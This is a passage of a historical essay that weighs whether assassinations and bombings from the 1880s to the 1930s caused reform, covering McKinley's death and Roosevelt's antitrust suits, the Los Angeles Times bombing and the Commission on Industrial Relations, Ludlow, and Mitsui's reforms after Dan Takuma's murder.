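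The major financial reforms of the period have separate, well-documented causes. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, after the banking panic of 1907 showed that the country had no public lender able to rescue solvent banks. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies disclose information about new shares, and the Banking Act of the same year insured deposits and separated commercial from investment banking. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934. These laws followed the crash of 1929, thousands of bank failures, a change of government and a Senate inquiry into how bankers had misled investors. Their provisions addressed the failures that the crash and the inquiry had exposed, just as Pennsylvania's mine law of 1870 addressed those exposed by the Avondale fire.

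Earlier, in March 1886, the anarchist Charles Gallo attacked the Paris Stock Exchange and injured one person. A court sent him to prison, but his attack did not change the exchange's rules either.

### Whether fear of revolution produced reform

Even if no particular bomb produced a reform, fear of revolution may have persuaded governments to insure workers, shorten their hours and tolerate their unions. Anarchist attacks surely added to that fear.

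Germany provides the best evidence for this view. It introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. In a message to the Reichstag in November 1881, the Kaiser said that repressing socialist excesses would not be enough and that the state must also improve workers' welfare. In 1884, Bismarck told deputies that without the Social Democrats, and the fear they inspired, even the modest progress so far would not have happened.

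Bismarck, however, was talking about a political party. The Social Democrats could still stand for election under the ban, and their vote rose from under half a million in 1878 to more than 1.4 million in 1890. The shootings of 1878 may have indirectly helped bring about the insurance, since Bismarck offered it partly to balance the repression that the attacks had made possible. But he had already suggested meeting some of the socialists' demands in 1871.

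Fear did not always make the powerful more generous. August Bebel, the Social Democrats' leader, quoted a telegram in which associations of German manufacturers, ironmasters and mine owners promised the emperor their full support for suppressing a "conscienceless fanaticism". Jensen says that Bismarck and the Italian prime minister Francesco Crispi used the fear of anarchists to pass laws that they then used against socialist parties, although the socialists did not support terrorism.

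The countries with the worst anarchist bombings did not tend to reform first, which suggests that bombs were not an important cause of reform. Britain largely escaped anarchist violence in the 1890s, yet it passed a workmen's compensation law in 1897, old-age pensions in 1908 and national insurance in 1911. It had the world's largest union movement and competitive elections in which many workers could vote. Spain suffered the bloodiest anarchist bombings of the 1890s and passed its first accident compensation law in 1900. France passed one in 1898, a few years after its own wave of bombings, but deputies had been considering accident compensation since 1880. This comparison is only suggestive, because it covers few countries and they differed greatly in wealth.

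Jensen thinks the influence ran mainly the other way, with reform reducing violence. In France and Italy, he argues, unions and legal strikes gave discontented workers another outlet, and attacks became rarer after 1900. In Spain, employers and governments kept the unions weak, police mistreated prisoners, and the attacks continued. The decline in France and Italy resembles the one in the Pennsylvania coalfields, where killings fell while the miners' union was strong.

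Russia is a harder case because the violence there was much greater. Revolutionaries killed about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907, and by one estimate anarchists were responsible for at least half of these deaths. The tsar also made real concessions in this period, including an elected parliament, but he promised it in October 1905, during a general strike that had stopped the railways and before most of the killings. The government responded to the killings with military courts that could try and execute a suspect within days.

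The effects of strikes and assassinations are easier to distinguish in Barcelona from 1919. In February, workers at the city's main electricity company, known as La Canadiense, went on strike. The strike spread until much of the city had no power or trams, and in April the Spanish government decreed an eight-hour day. Fear of revolution, heightened by events in Russia, probably influenced ministers, but the pressure came from a mass strike. Over the next few years, gunmen working for employers fought anarchist gunmen in the city. By one count, they killed more than 700 people between January 1919 and December 1923, including employers and many union leaders, some of them moderates who opposed the violence. Anarchists also killed the prime minister, Eduardo Dato, in 1921. In September 1923, General Miguel Primo de Rivera seized power, and his dictatorship suppressed the anarchist unions.

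## The assassination of President McKinley and antitrust enforcement, 1901

The assassination of President William McKinley led to new laws against anarchists and changed how the American government treated large companies. Leon Czolgosz, an anarchist, shot McKinley in Buffalo on 6 September 1901. McKinley died eight days later, and his vice president, Theodore Roosevelt, succeeded him. Within six months the government was suing one of the largest companies in the country. The evidence of an effect on industry regulation is better for this killing than for any other of the period, and the effect depended on how far Roosevelt's views differed from McKinley's.

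### The merger wave and the Sherman Act

The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 prohibited combinations and conspiracies that restrained trade between the states. Offenders faced fines or prison, government lawyers could ask a court to stop the conduct, and anyone it had injured could sue for three times their losses.

In 1895 the Supreme Court narrowed the Sherman Antitrust Act in *United States v. E. C. Knight*. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought several Philadelphia rivals, which gave it about 98 per cent of the country's refining capacity. The Court held that manufacturing was not commerce, so federal power over interstate commerce did not extend to a merger of manufacturers. In 1897 and 1898 it ruled that railways broke the law when they fixed rates together. Competitors therefore could not form a cartel, but it seemed they could merge into a single company.

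Between 1898 and 1902, mergers absorbed more than 2,600 firms. Baker and colleagues estimate that the resulting companies had over $6 billion in capital, when the country's annual output averaged less than $20 billion. Many of these companies controlled more than 70 per cent of their national market. The mergers had several causes, but the Supreme Court's rulings probably encouraged them.

McKinley's administration began only three antitrust cases in four and a half years, none against a manufacturer. The defendants included coal dealers in California and livestock dealers in Kansas City. His attorneys general said the *Knight* ruling prevented them from doing more. Baker and colleagues find this unconvincing, because *Knight* was an unusually weak case. The refineries were all in Pennsylvania, which could have used its own corporation law to block the purchase, and the government had not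 documented any actual restraint of trade. The administration never tried a stronger case, which might well have succeeded.

Roosevelt, by contrast, had introduced a tax on corporate franchises as governor of New York and stopped the reappointment of a corrupt insurance regulator. In his annual message of 1900 he accused large corporations of crushing competitors and raising prices, and proposed that they publish fuller accounts so that legislators could decide what else to do. The insurance companies asked Thomas Platt, who ran the state's Republican party, to get rid of him. Roosevelt was too popular to drop, so his opponents had him nominated as McKinley's running mate. Mark Hanna, the businessman who managed McKinley's campaigns, worked quietly against the choice. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he complained that there was "only one life between that madman and the Presidency".

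As governor, Roosevelt never said how he thought the federal government should use the Sherman Act, and as a candidate he defended McKinley's record. In September 1901 investors could guess that he would be harder on the trusts (large business combinations) than McKinley, but they could not know what he would do.

### Share prices while McKinley was dying

The shooting happened just as the New York Stock Exchange closed for the day, so investors first reacted the following morning. Baker and colleagues focus on four trading days when investors received important news.

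| Trading day | News | Average change in share prices | Extra change for recently merged firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | McKinley has been shot | −6.2% | −1.75 points |
| 9 September | Doctors expect him to recover | +3.3% | +1.97 points |
| 13 September | He is close to death | −5.1% | −1.41 points |
| 16 September | Roosevelt promises to continue McKinley's policies | +4.9% | +1.97 points |

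The fall on 7 September was unusually large. In six other cases where someone fired at a president or president-elect, from Abraham Lincoln to Ronald Reagan, share prices fell by an average of 1.6 per cent. The comparison is rough, because some of the shootings took place while the exchange was closed, and it stopped trading soon after the attack on John F. Kennedy. The closest match came in 1955, when shares fell 6.6 per cent after Dwight Eisenhower had a heart attack, apparently because investors thought he would not stand again and a Democrat would win the next election.

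A fall in the whole market could reflect many worries besides antitrust. Baker and colleagues therefore compared companies that stricter enforcement would threaten with companies that had less to fear. They had good enough price records for 48 firms, 28 of them railways and 20 industrial companies. They classed half as exposed: industrial companies formed by mergers since 1895, and railways that had taken part in mergers between 1899 and 1901. Using prices from the 75 trading days before September as the baseline, they calculated each share's abnormal return for each day from 4 to 21 September. They then estimated an equation of this form:

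abnormal return = firm effect + day effect + λ × recent merger + controls + error

"Recent merger" is 1 for an exposed firm and 0 for any other. The firm effect accounts for shares that did well or badly throughout the period, and the day effect accounts for anything that moved all the shares on a given day. Each of the four dates has its own λ (lambda), which measures how much more the exposed firms gained or lost than the others. The table's last column shows these figures. On 7 September, the exposed firms lost about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than the others, depending on the controls.

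Because McKinley seemed to recover before he died, the effect on stock prices of Roosevelt's possible succession can be separated from the effect of fear of unrest. Investors already knew on 7 September that an anarchist had shot the president. If they mainly feared anarchists, good news about McKinley's health should not have raised prices much, since the anarchists were as dangerous as before. Nor should prices have dropped so far again on 13 September, when the doctors' bulletins made it much clearer that Roosevelt would soon be president but added little information about anarchism. The rise on 16 September is harder still to explain by unrest. McKinley was dead by then, and the new information was that Roosevelt would keep the cabinet and continue his predecessor's policy "absolutely unbroken". In Kellogg Insight's *Should Antitrust Laws Really Be Changed* (2019), Frydman admits that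 the analysis would be "a lot less convincing" if McKinley had died at once.

Baker and colleagues say the first losses were largely reversed on 9 September, but by their own averages stocks regained only about half of what they had lost. Bankers and the Treasury had stepped in to support the market after the shooting, which may have contributed to the recovery. A president's death may also alarm investors more than his wounding, whoever replaces him. These complications affect the results for the whole market more than the comparison between firms. The exposed firms lost about the same amount relative to the others on both bad days, and regained it on both good ones.

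Some companies stood to gain from tougher enforcement. Glucose Sugar Refining, for example, was a weaker competitor of American Sugar Refining, and its own merger plan had recently failed. Shares in firms with failed mergers did about 2 to 3 percentage points better than others on the bad days and rose less on the good days. A general fear of anarchists would not easily explain that pattern.

### Checks on the result and its limits

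The merged firms differed from the others in ways that might have affected the result. A third of them had ties to J. P. Morgan or Standard Oil, the largest donors to McKinley's campaign, compared with a twelfth of the rest. Controlling for these ties made little difference, nor did controlling for directors who had known Roosevelt at Harvard or for how much financial information each firm published. Roosevelt was also less attached than McKinley to high tariffs, but controlling for each firm's dependence on exports left the estimates almost unchanged.

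Labour policy was harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues looked at October 1902, when Roosevelt announced he would bring both sides of a Pennsylvania coal strike to the White House instead of sending the troops the mine owners wanted. The merged firms did not lose ground on that news, which suggests they were not especially sensitive to labour policy, but the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

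With only 48 firms, a few unusual share movements could have produced the result. In their 2020 revision, Baker and colleagues left out each firm in turn, then each pair of firms, and found much the same pattern. They also compared the gaps between merged and other firms on the four dates with the gaps on the 75 earlier trading days. Gaps this extreme on all four dates would arise by chance about once in ten thousand times. The estimates for individual dates are less secure. In the simplest version of the equation, the extra losses on the two bad days are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the loss on 13 September is not significant even at that level once the equation includes every control.

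Even a precise estimate would measure investors' expectations. An extra fall of 1.75 points could mean that they saw a small chance of ruinous lawsuits or a large chance of mild ones. They might have expected new laws instead, but this is unlikely because nearly all of the 45 antitrust measures proposed in Congress over the previous twenty years had failed. Investors could also be wrong, as they were on 16 September when they believed Roosevelt's promise to carry on as before, which he broke five months later. The sample also leaves out Standard Oil, the most famous trust, because its shares did not trade on the New York exchange.

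### The Northern Securities suit

In November 1901 J. P. Morgan set up the Northern Securities Company to hold the shares of two competing railways, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern, along with a third line that connected them to Chicago. The company had $300 million in capital and could have monopolised rail transport across much of the north-west. Roosevelt asked the attorney general, Philander Knox, to study secretly whether the government could challenge it. Knox, whom McKinley had appointed, concluded that the government had a reasonable chance of winning with a better argument than the one it had used in *Knight*.

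He announced the suit on 19 February 1902, after the market had closed. The news surprised Wall Street, which was waiting for the Supreme Court to reject a separate case Minnesota had brought against the company. Morgan went to Washington and told Roosevelt to "send your man to my man", so that the two men could correct any mistake the company had made. Roosevelt went ahead with the suit.

This gave Baker and colleagues a second test, in which the news was only about antitrust. Between 20 February and 1 March, shares in the recently merged firms lost about 1.3 per cent relative to the others, close to their extra losses on the bad days in September. None of the railways in the Northern Securities group was in the sample, so investors were marking down companies outside the group. The merged firms' shares had started to slip on the 19th, before the announcement. Roosevelt had asked Hanna's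 opinion of Northern Securities the day before, and word may have got out. Counting from the 18th or 19th roughly doubles the estimated loss.

The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1904, by five votes to four, and the merger wave ended at about the same time. Roosevelt's administration began 43 antitrust cases, including ones against Standard Oil, American Tobacco and the chemical company Du Pont. Enforcement continued under his successor, William Howard Taft, who brought more suits in four years than Roosevelt had in nearly eight. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil and American Tobacco.

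In 1903 Congress created a post of assistant attorney general to take charge of antitrust cases. It also passed the Elkins Act, which targeted the secret discounts that railways gave to large shippers. dwkcommentaries' *Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 Election as U.S. President* names that act and the Northern Securities case as the two main achievements of Roosevelt's first term in regulating interstate business. But Roosevelt repeatedly asked for new antitrust laws with little success, so most of the change came from enforcing the existing one.

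Stricter enforcement may have reduced profits as well as share prices. In the 2018 version of their paper, Baker and colleagues compared railways' accounts before and after Roosevelt took office. Profits relative to assets fell by half a percentage point more at the recently merged railways than at the others, a difference equal to about 10 per cent of the 1901 average. The 2020 revision, which measured profits against shareholders' equity and included industrial firms, put the relative fall at about 18 per cent of the 1900 average. It found no sign that the merged firms had cut investment. The profit figures are weaker evidence than the daily share prices, because much besides antitrust changed for these companies between 1901 and 1905. The estimated effect on railway profit margins, for instance, is much smaller once the comparison allows for earlier trends.

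### Whether McKinley would have acted himself

Kevin Phillips and H. Wayne Morgan have argued that McKinley would have acted against the trusts in his second term, and the Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Modern American Presidency, by Lewis L. Gould* reports that Morgan's revised biography credits him with a firm policy on trusts. If they are right, policy was already moving towards enforcement, and the assassination changed much less than it seems to have.

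The best evidence for this view is McKinley's *Annual Message to Congress (1899)*. He said that trusts which stifled competition and controlled prices "should early claim the attention of the Congress". He added that if lawmakers could extend the existing law to control monopolies more certainly, they should do so "without delay". He also pointed to a federal commission holding long hearings on the subject.

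But in the message McKinley asked Congress to establish the extent of its powers and the states to pass uniform laws. He summarised the Sherman Act at length, calling it "comprehensive and stringent", without promising to use it against any merger. To show that the government already enforced it, he cited two railway cases that earlier administrations had started. In the 21 months between the message and the shooting, in the middle of the merger wave, he brought no suit against a merged company.

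People who knew the administration disagreed about what it would do. Before the assassination, Hanna had warned the banker Morgan that the planned railway company would probably force the government to act. James J. Hill, who had large holdings in the railways involved, did not believe that McKinley would enforce the act. Investors seem to have agreed with Hill, since share prices responded so differently to the two presidents, but those prices cannot prove what McKinley would have done in the remaining three and a half years of his term.

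Roosevelt was no radical. *Teddy Roosevelt Discusses Trust-busting* (Teaching American History) notes that his first message to Congress began by condemning the assassin and the anarchists, then warned against rash laws on business before turning to how to restrain the trusts. In the same message, he wrote that the old laws were "no longer sufficient" for the new industrial economy (Roosevelt, 1901, *President Roosevelt and the Trusts*). He might have won the presidency in 1904 without the assassination, in which case McKinley's death brought the change in antitrust enforcement forward by about three and a half years. If the Republicans had instead chosen somebody closer to Hanna, the change might have come much later or in a weaker form.

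### Why the death of a company head is different

McKinley's death changed policy because the president could decide whether to sue under the Sherman Act, McKinley had hardly used that power, and his vice president, Theodore Roosevelt, disagreed with him. Czolgosz's aims had no bearing on the outcome, since anarchists wanted to abolish the state and had no interest in its enforcing competition law. Killing a president does not reliably favour reform. Lincoln's murder brought in Andrew Johnson, who obstructed Congress's efforts to protect freed slaves. More often a vice president broadly shares the president's views, which may be why the market reacted so little to most of the other shootings.

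A company head can lobby officials and give money to campaigns, but he cannot decide whether the government sues his firm or what the law requires of it. When he dies, the directors usually choose a successor who helped to make the existing policy or at least accepts it. The successor answers to the same shareholders and faces the same competitors, laws, legislators and regulators. If Berkman had killed Frick in 1892, Carnegie would still have controlled the steel company, and he had already decided that Homestead would be non-union. When J. P. Morgan died of natural causes in 1913, his son took over the bank, and the change of leadership did not alter the rules it worked under.

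A founder who controls a company may be harder to replace, particularly if he has held it to a policy that nobody else there supports. His death could then change how the firm behaves, but the new policy would be voluntary. The next head could abandon it, and competitors could ignore it from the start. The killing could change the rules only if people in government responded to it, through agenda-setting or backlash.

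## The bombing of the Los Angeles Times and the Commission on Industrial Relations, 1910–1916

The bombing of the Los Angeles Times put labour conflict on the federal agenda and also provoked a backlash against unions. On 1 October 1910 an explosion and fire destroyed the newspaper's building and killed 20 or 21 of its workers. In December 1911 James McNamara, a union man, pleaded guilty to the murders. His plea badly damaged organised labour in Los Angeles, and federal prosecutors later convicted most of the leaders of the ironworkers' union. The plea also prompted a group of reformers to ask for a federal inquiry into the conflict between employers and workers, which Congress set up in August 1912.

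### The ironworkers' campaign

The International Association of Bridge and Structural Iron Workers represented the men who put up steel bridges and tall buildings. About one in a hundred of them died at work each year, according to Hannon's *McNamara Bombing Case (1911)*. In 1905 the union struck against the American Bridge Company, a subsidiary of U.S. Steel that had passed work to a non-union firm. The company offered to use only union labour in future, but the union then demanded that it make a sister company do the same, and the talks failed. In 1906 the main firms in the industry, organised as the National Erectors' Association, adopted the open shop, meaning they would hire workers whether or not they belonged to a union. In practice they stopped negotiating with the union.

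From the summer of 1905, union officials paid men to bomb non-union building sites. The men attacked about 70 sites between 1908 and 1911, usually causing around $1,000 in damage and no deaths. The officials aimed to intimidate employers and make the open shop too expensive to keep.

The bombings worked on some firms. Goffard, in *Two brothers and 16 sticks of dynamite*, a Los Angeles Times retrospective, writes that businesses in state after state gave in and signed union contracts. Hannon agrees that small firms did, and credits the bombs with making ironworking one of the better-paid building trades. But wage figures in *Federal Industrial Commission Urged* (1911), from The Survey, a magazine for social workers, suggest that most of the gains came before the bombings. A New York ironworker's daily pay rose from $2.50 in 1898 to $4.50 in 1905, while employers recognised the union, but had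 reached only $5 by 1911. A building boom also kept ironworkers in demand, so even the later rise may have had little to do with the bombings.

The large firms held out against the union. By 1915 the Erectors' Association had a bigger share of the business than before the dispute began. Luke Grant, who studied the dispute for the new federal commission, concluded that the bombings had made the association's members more determined to avoid the union.

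### The guilty pleas and the defeat in Los Angeles

Harrison Gray Otis, the owner of the Times, was the best-known opponent of unions in Los Angeles. The city's main employers' association threatened firms that hired union workers with boycotts and the loss of bank credit. Employers in heavily unionised San Francisco complained that they could not compete, and told their workers that pay would have to fall unless it rose in Los Angeles. San Francisco's unions therefore backed a strike by Los Angeles metalworkers that began in June 1910. The city council banned picketing and police arrested 472 strikers, but union membership in the city grew by 60 per cent, according to an entry on the bombing in the historian Erik Loomis's series *This Day in Labor History* at Lawyers, Guns & Money.

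Detectives arrested James McNamara and his brother John, the ironworkers' secretary-treasurer, in April 1911. Unions across the country raised money for their defence, believing that employers had framed the brothers. One of their lawyers, the socialist Job Harriman, was also running for mayor and came first in the autumn primary. The prosecutors wanted guilty pleas before the final vote. On 1 December James pleaded guilty to the Times murders, and John to a later bombing of a local ironworks. On 5 December, election day, a judge sentenced James to life in prison and John to fifteen years. According to Hannon, Harriman lost by 20,000 votes.

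Hannon thinks the race was too close to call until the pleas. The pleas surely lost Harriman votes, but nobody can say how many, partly because women were voting in a Los Angeles city election for the first time. The longer setback for the unions is also hard to measure. Hannon puts it at twenty years, and Lawyers, Guns & Money says union membership remained unusually low until the 1950s. The unions had also been weak in Los Angeles before 1910, so the bombing may have ended a promising recovery rather than a strong movement. Lawyers, Guns & Money adds that the city's employers promised in the plea bargain to end their open-shop campaign, then ignored the promise.

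Federal prosecutors then pursued the union's national leaders. President William Howard Taft had met Otis in October 1911 and become convinced that the ironworkers had broken federal law. A grand jury in Indianapolis indicted 54 men, and at the end of 1912 a jury convicted 39 of them, including nearly all the union's senior officers. An appeals court later reversed six of the convictions. The prosecutors relied on existing laws against conspiracy and carrying explosives between states, so they did not need new ones. Los Angeles had also banned picketing before the explosion.

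### The petition to President Taft

The reformers petitioned only after the guilty pleas, which came fourteen months after the explosion. Until then, union leaders had denied that unions were involved, and some had blamed a gas leak. The reformers would have found it difficult to present the bombing as a sign of workers' desperation while the labour movement denied that any worker had done it.

The petitioners presented their text to Taft on 30 December 1911, and The Survey printed it in full. They included the campaigner Florence Kelley, Rabbi Stephen Wise, the lawyer Louis Brandeis (later a Supreme Court justice) and Lillian Wald, who had founded a centre for New York's immigrant poor. They began with the McNamara case and rejected violence outright. But they argued that workers had reason to distrust the law, because police and soldiers acted quickly against pickets while legislatures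 and courts were slow to deal with child labour, dangerous work and long hours. They said a criminal trial could not examine this "larger lawlessness".

The petitioners asked for a commission with as much money, expertise and power to compel testimony as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. They wanted it to report on the structural iron trade within six months, then study how the law treated unions and what strikes cost. It would also look at ways of keeping the peace, such as Australia's minimum-wage boards and Wisconsin's industrial commission.

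Other contributors to the same issue of The Survey expected the bombing to hurt reform. Henry Seager, an economist at Columbia University, warned that Americans would not support more liberal labour laws until the violence stopped. W. B. Dickson, a former vice president of U.S. Steel, thought the company was right to refuse to deal with unions until they gave up violence and several of their usual practices, including the closed shop and the boycott.

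Taft recommended the commission to Congress on 2 February 1912 in *Message to the Congress Concerning the Work of the Interior Department* (Taft, 1912), which dealt mainly with public land and Alaska and did not mention the bombing. As examples of the danger of labor disputes, he gave railway strikes in France and England, American coal strikes and a recent walkout by New York's street cleaners.

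Taft's wording, however, shows that he or his drafter had used the petition. The petitioners wanted a study of the "scope and methods and resources" of federal and state labour bureaus, to help the bureaus meet responsibilities that the commission's work would define. Taft asked for a study of their "scope, methods, and resources" and gave the same reason in nearly the same words. He left out the petitioners' request for a special report on the iron trade, which was the request most closely tied to the bombing.

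These documents link the bombing to the commission more directly than any evidence links the shooting of Frick to the Anti-Pinkerton Act. They do not prove that Congress would have done nothing without the bombing. Congress had set up an earlier industrial commission in 1898 without such an attack, and Taft himself wrote that a new inquiry "can not long be postponed" in any event. A large textile strike in Lawrence, Massachusetts, also led to congressional hearings in March 1912, while Congress was considering the proposal. Fink (1996), in *Expert Advice*, a study of the intellectuals who worked for the commission, calls the McNamaras' conviction the "final public spur" to a campaign by reformers, clergy and sympathetic businessmen. That seems about right, since the bombing probably hastened the commission and helped to give it a wide remit, but the demand for an inquiry had other sources.

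### Frank Walsh's commission

The act of 23 August 1912 created a nine-member Commission on Industrial Relations, divided equally between employers, unions and the public. Taft did not name his choices until December, after he had lost the presidential election, and the Senate did not confirm several of them, so his successor, Woodrow Wilson, chose most of the members. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2014) argues that Taft's commission would have been much friendlier to business. The election therefore did much to shape the inquiry that followed the bombing.

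Wilson appointed Frank Walsh, a Kansas City lawyer who openly sided with labour, as chairman. Walsh held 154 days of public hearings around the country. He questioned workers, union leaders and reformers, as well as Otis, Walter Drew of the Erectors' Association, and Andrew Carnegie, who denied responsibility for events at Homestead. Walsh described the hearings as a trial before "the great jury of the American public".

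The commission also had a research staff, led from June 1914 by Charles McCarthy, who had built up Wisconsin's office for drafting state laws. McCarthy wanted to produce bills that Congress could pass. One of his staff, Selig Perlman, drafted a bill that protected the right to organise and strike and banned a long list of employer practices. If an industry in a locality still had no union six months after the law passed, the government would presume that employers had prevented one. A federal council could then set wages and hours there, subject to review by the courts.

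Congress gave the commission $450,000 in four instalments, and by February 1915 it was running out of money. Walsh kept the hearings going and dismissed much of the research staff, then removed McCarthy when he objected. The two men had also fallen out over John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had been at university with McCarthy and whom Walsh was investigating. The commission lost many of the people who could have turned its evidence into legislation some months before it had to report.

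The members could not agree on a final report. The volume published by the Commission on Industrial Relations contains a report by Basil Manly, who had replaced McCarthy, and separate reports and statements by the commissioners. Manly blamed industrial unrest on the unequal distribution of wealth, unemployment, unfair laws and courts, and employers' refusal to let workers organise. Walsh and the three union members supported him. John Commons, a Wisconsin economist, and Florence Harriman thought this put too much of the blame on employers, and proposed impartial boards to deal with labour disputes. The three employers backed them with reservations. Five commissioners therefore supported the Commons report and four supported Manly's, which is why Lawyers, Guns & Money calls the Commons report the majority report, while Hannon calls it a dissent.

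Congress did little with either. Fink concludes that the commission was more useful to unions as propaganda than as a source of policy. He thinks the fight between Walsh and the research staff had weakened it before the First World War drew attention elsewhere.

### The commission and labour law

In the Clayton Act of October 1914, about ten months before the commission finished its report, Congress declared that human labour was not an article of commerce and limited court orders against strikes. The American Federation of Labor had been campaigning for such protection since 1906, and the Democrats had promised it in 1908, before the bombing. Walsh's early hearings may have helped a little, but the union's campaign and the Democrats' promise explain the act well enough.

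The bombing did not turn Congress against labour either. In early 1913, just after the convictions in Indianapolis, Congress passed a spending bill that barred the Justice Department from using certain antitrust funds to prosecute unions. Taft vetoed it, but Wilson signed a new version a few months later. The backlash was severe in Los Angeles and in the ironworkers' union, but it did not stop measures that labour already had the votes to pass.

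The Adamson Act of September 1916 set an eight-hour day for railway workers in interstate trade, about a year after the commission's report. When four railway unions threatened to stop the country's trains, Congress passed the act within days to prevent the strike. Austin Garretson, who spoke for the unions, had served on the commission, but the unions' ability to halt rail traffic mattered far more than anything he had signed as a commissioner.

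According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, the commission's findings probably influenced the Democrats' pro-labour platform of 1916. Fink is more sceptical and links the commission only loosely to a few minor laws.

It had a clearer influence on some of the people who later ran labour policy. In 1918 Walsh and Taft co-chaired the National War Labor Board, which defended workers' right to join unions during the war. William Leiserson, who had been McCarthy's assistant, joined the National Labor Relations Board in 1939. That board enforced the Wagner Act of 1935, which guaranteed the right to organise and, like Perlman's draft, listed unfair practices by employers.

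The Wagner Act regulated industry in the way the petitioners of 1911 had hoped. But it came after six years of economic depression, large Democratic election victories and a wave of strikes in 1934, which explain its passage much better than the commission's report, by then two decades old. The commission contributed ideas and experienced people. The Erectors' Association's open-shop campaign, which had survived six years of bombing, shrank to almost nothing after the Supreme Court upheld the act in 1937.

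### Ludlow and Rockefeller

The commission's most famous hearings dealt with the massacre of miners' families at Ludlow, Colorado. In September 1913 miners in southern Colorado went on strike against the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which the Rockefeller family controlled. The company owned the miners' homes, dominated the local courts and kept an armed private police force. On 20 April 1914 state troops attacked the strikers' tent camp at Ludlow, and the camp burned down. Two women and eleven children suffocated in a pit beneath a tent. Counts of the other deaths differ. Federal soldiers stopped the fighting at the end of April, and the strike failed.

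Rockefeller responded by hiring a publicity man, Ivy Lee, and a former Canadian labour minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King. King devised what became known as the Colorado Plan, which the company introduced voluntarily in October 1915. Miners elected representatives to take complaints to the managers, but the company still refused to recognise their union. In the same year Colorado set up an industrial commission and a workmen's compensation system. Ludlow may have hastened both, though many states already had compensation laws.

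On 4 July 1914, between the massacre and the plan, a bomb exploded prematurely in a New York apartment building and killed three anarchists and a woman. Century Ireland's *Four dead as bomb accidentally explodes in New York apartment* (1914) counts the woman among the plotters, but the modern introduction to Williams's *A Word Regarding Violence* (1914), an editorial in a radical union newspaper, describes her as an uninvolved tenant. The intended target is also uncertain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Anger and Anarchy on Wall Street* identifies it as Rockefeller's home in Tarrytown, north of the city, while Century Ireland names a nearby courtroom where several anarchists were about to stand trial. A week later Alexander Berkman, long out of prison, called the dead martyrs at a memorial meeting. He did not deny that they had planned to attack the Rockefeller estate, according to the history site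 Writers of Wrongs.

The plot cannot explain why Rockefeller turned to King, because his foundation had approached King in early June, a month before the explosion and about six weeks after Ludlow. The massacre and the public anger over it are the most likely reasons. The plot could have made Rockefeller more eager to settle matters in Colorado, but there is no good evidence that it did. In September 1915 he toured the company's mining camps and met the miners, which does not suggest that he was acting out of fear. In August 1914, the month after the explosion, the New York police did, however, form a special squad to deal with bombs and anarchists.

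The hearings probably did affect the company. In January 1915 Rockefeller, whom King had coached, told the commission that he accepted unions in principle and knew little about how his managers had handled the strike. Walsh called him back in May and confronted him with evidence that he had supported the managers' campaign against the union all along. Lawyers, Guns & Money credits this embarrassment with pushing Rockefeller towards company unions, which represented workers but were controlled by the employer. King had been working on the idea before either hearing, so the hearings cannot have started it, but they may well have made it harder for Rockefeller to drop the plan. The company introduced it only five months after the second hearing.

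The bombing therefore played a small, indirect part in what happened in Colorado. It helped to create the commission that gave Walsh the power to question Rockefeller, but Walsh used that power because of Ludlow. The plan gave the miners a way to complain, and other large companies copied it over the next few years. The company could withdraw the plan at any time, and the miners had no independent union to defend it. In 1935 the Wagner Act made it illegal for employers to dominate or finance organisations of this kind.

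## Killings in Japan and Italy that were followed by reform

Two killings in Japan give more reason than the plot against Rockefeller to think that attacks can change policy. In 1932 a nationalist shot the head of Mitsui, the country's largest business group, and within two years Mitsui had endowed a large charity, sold shares to the public and withdrawn its owning family from management. In 2022 a man with a grievance against the Unification Church killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. Japan then passed a law on donations, and its courts dissolved the church. In Italy, armed left-wing groups attacked managers at the carmaker Fiat and later murdered three advisers on labour reform. Much of what the advisers had worked on became law, although their killers had wanted to stop it.

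### Dan Takuma and Mitsui's "conversion"

Mitsui was one of the *zaibatsu*, each a group of companies in many industries that a single family controlled through a holding company. In 1929 it mined about 15 per cent of Japan's coal and handled a fifth of its foreign trade. In *財閥の改革者*, a study of two zaibatsu reformers, Udagawa (2006) describes how resentment of these groups grew during the depression, when many farming families went hungry. People also saw the zaibatsu as the paymasters of ineffective party politicians.

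In the autumn of 1931 newspapers accused Mitsui's bank of betraying the country by buying dollars, which would gain in value if Japan left the gold standard. Udagawa thinks the purchases were legitimate. Britain had just left gold, the bank had 80 million yen tied up in London, and it needed dollars to meet its commitments. Two other banks bought more. But Mitsui's bank could not defend itself without revealing its losses in London, which might have started a run on deposits. Demonstrators broke into its head office, and the Mitsui family received threats. On 5 March 1932 a member of a small nationalist group killed Dan Takuma, who ran the holding company. (Dan was his family name.)

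At first the murder left Mitsui without a leader. According to TIME's *Greatest Shakedown*, the firm avoided naming a single successor because he would have been the next target. In September 1933 the family put Ikeda Seihin, the head of the bank, in charge. His reforms became known as Mitsui's *tenkō*, or conversion.

The Mitsui family endowed a foundation for social and cultural causes with 30 million yen, about 3 per cent of the combined capital of Mitsui's companies in 1930. It gave away 13.6 million yen between 1934 and 1941. Most of its investment income came from shares in Mitsui's own bank and trust company, so part of the gift stayed invested in the group. Ikeda also sold shares in several companies to the public. In early 1934 he persuaded the family members who headed the bank, the trading company and the mining company to retire, and forced out the trading company's chief manager,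 whom the press had attacked for putting profit above the national interest. In 1936 he introduced compulsory retirement ages and, at 70, became the first to leave under them.

All of these measures were voluntary. Lynn's 1989 thesis, *The Mitsui Zaibatsu Tenkō, 1932-1936*, concludes that Mitsui acted mainly because of outside pressure rather than money troubles, but that most of the reforms had precedents in the firm's history. Ikeda had organised a public sale of the bank's shares in 1919, and had long thought that family members without business ability should not run companies. Hori (2016), in *Seihin Ikeda's Perspectives on Management*, argues that Ikeda used public criticism of the zaibatsu to win the family over.

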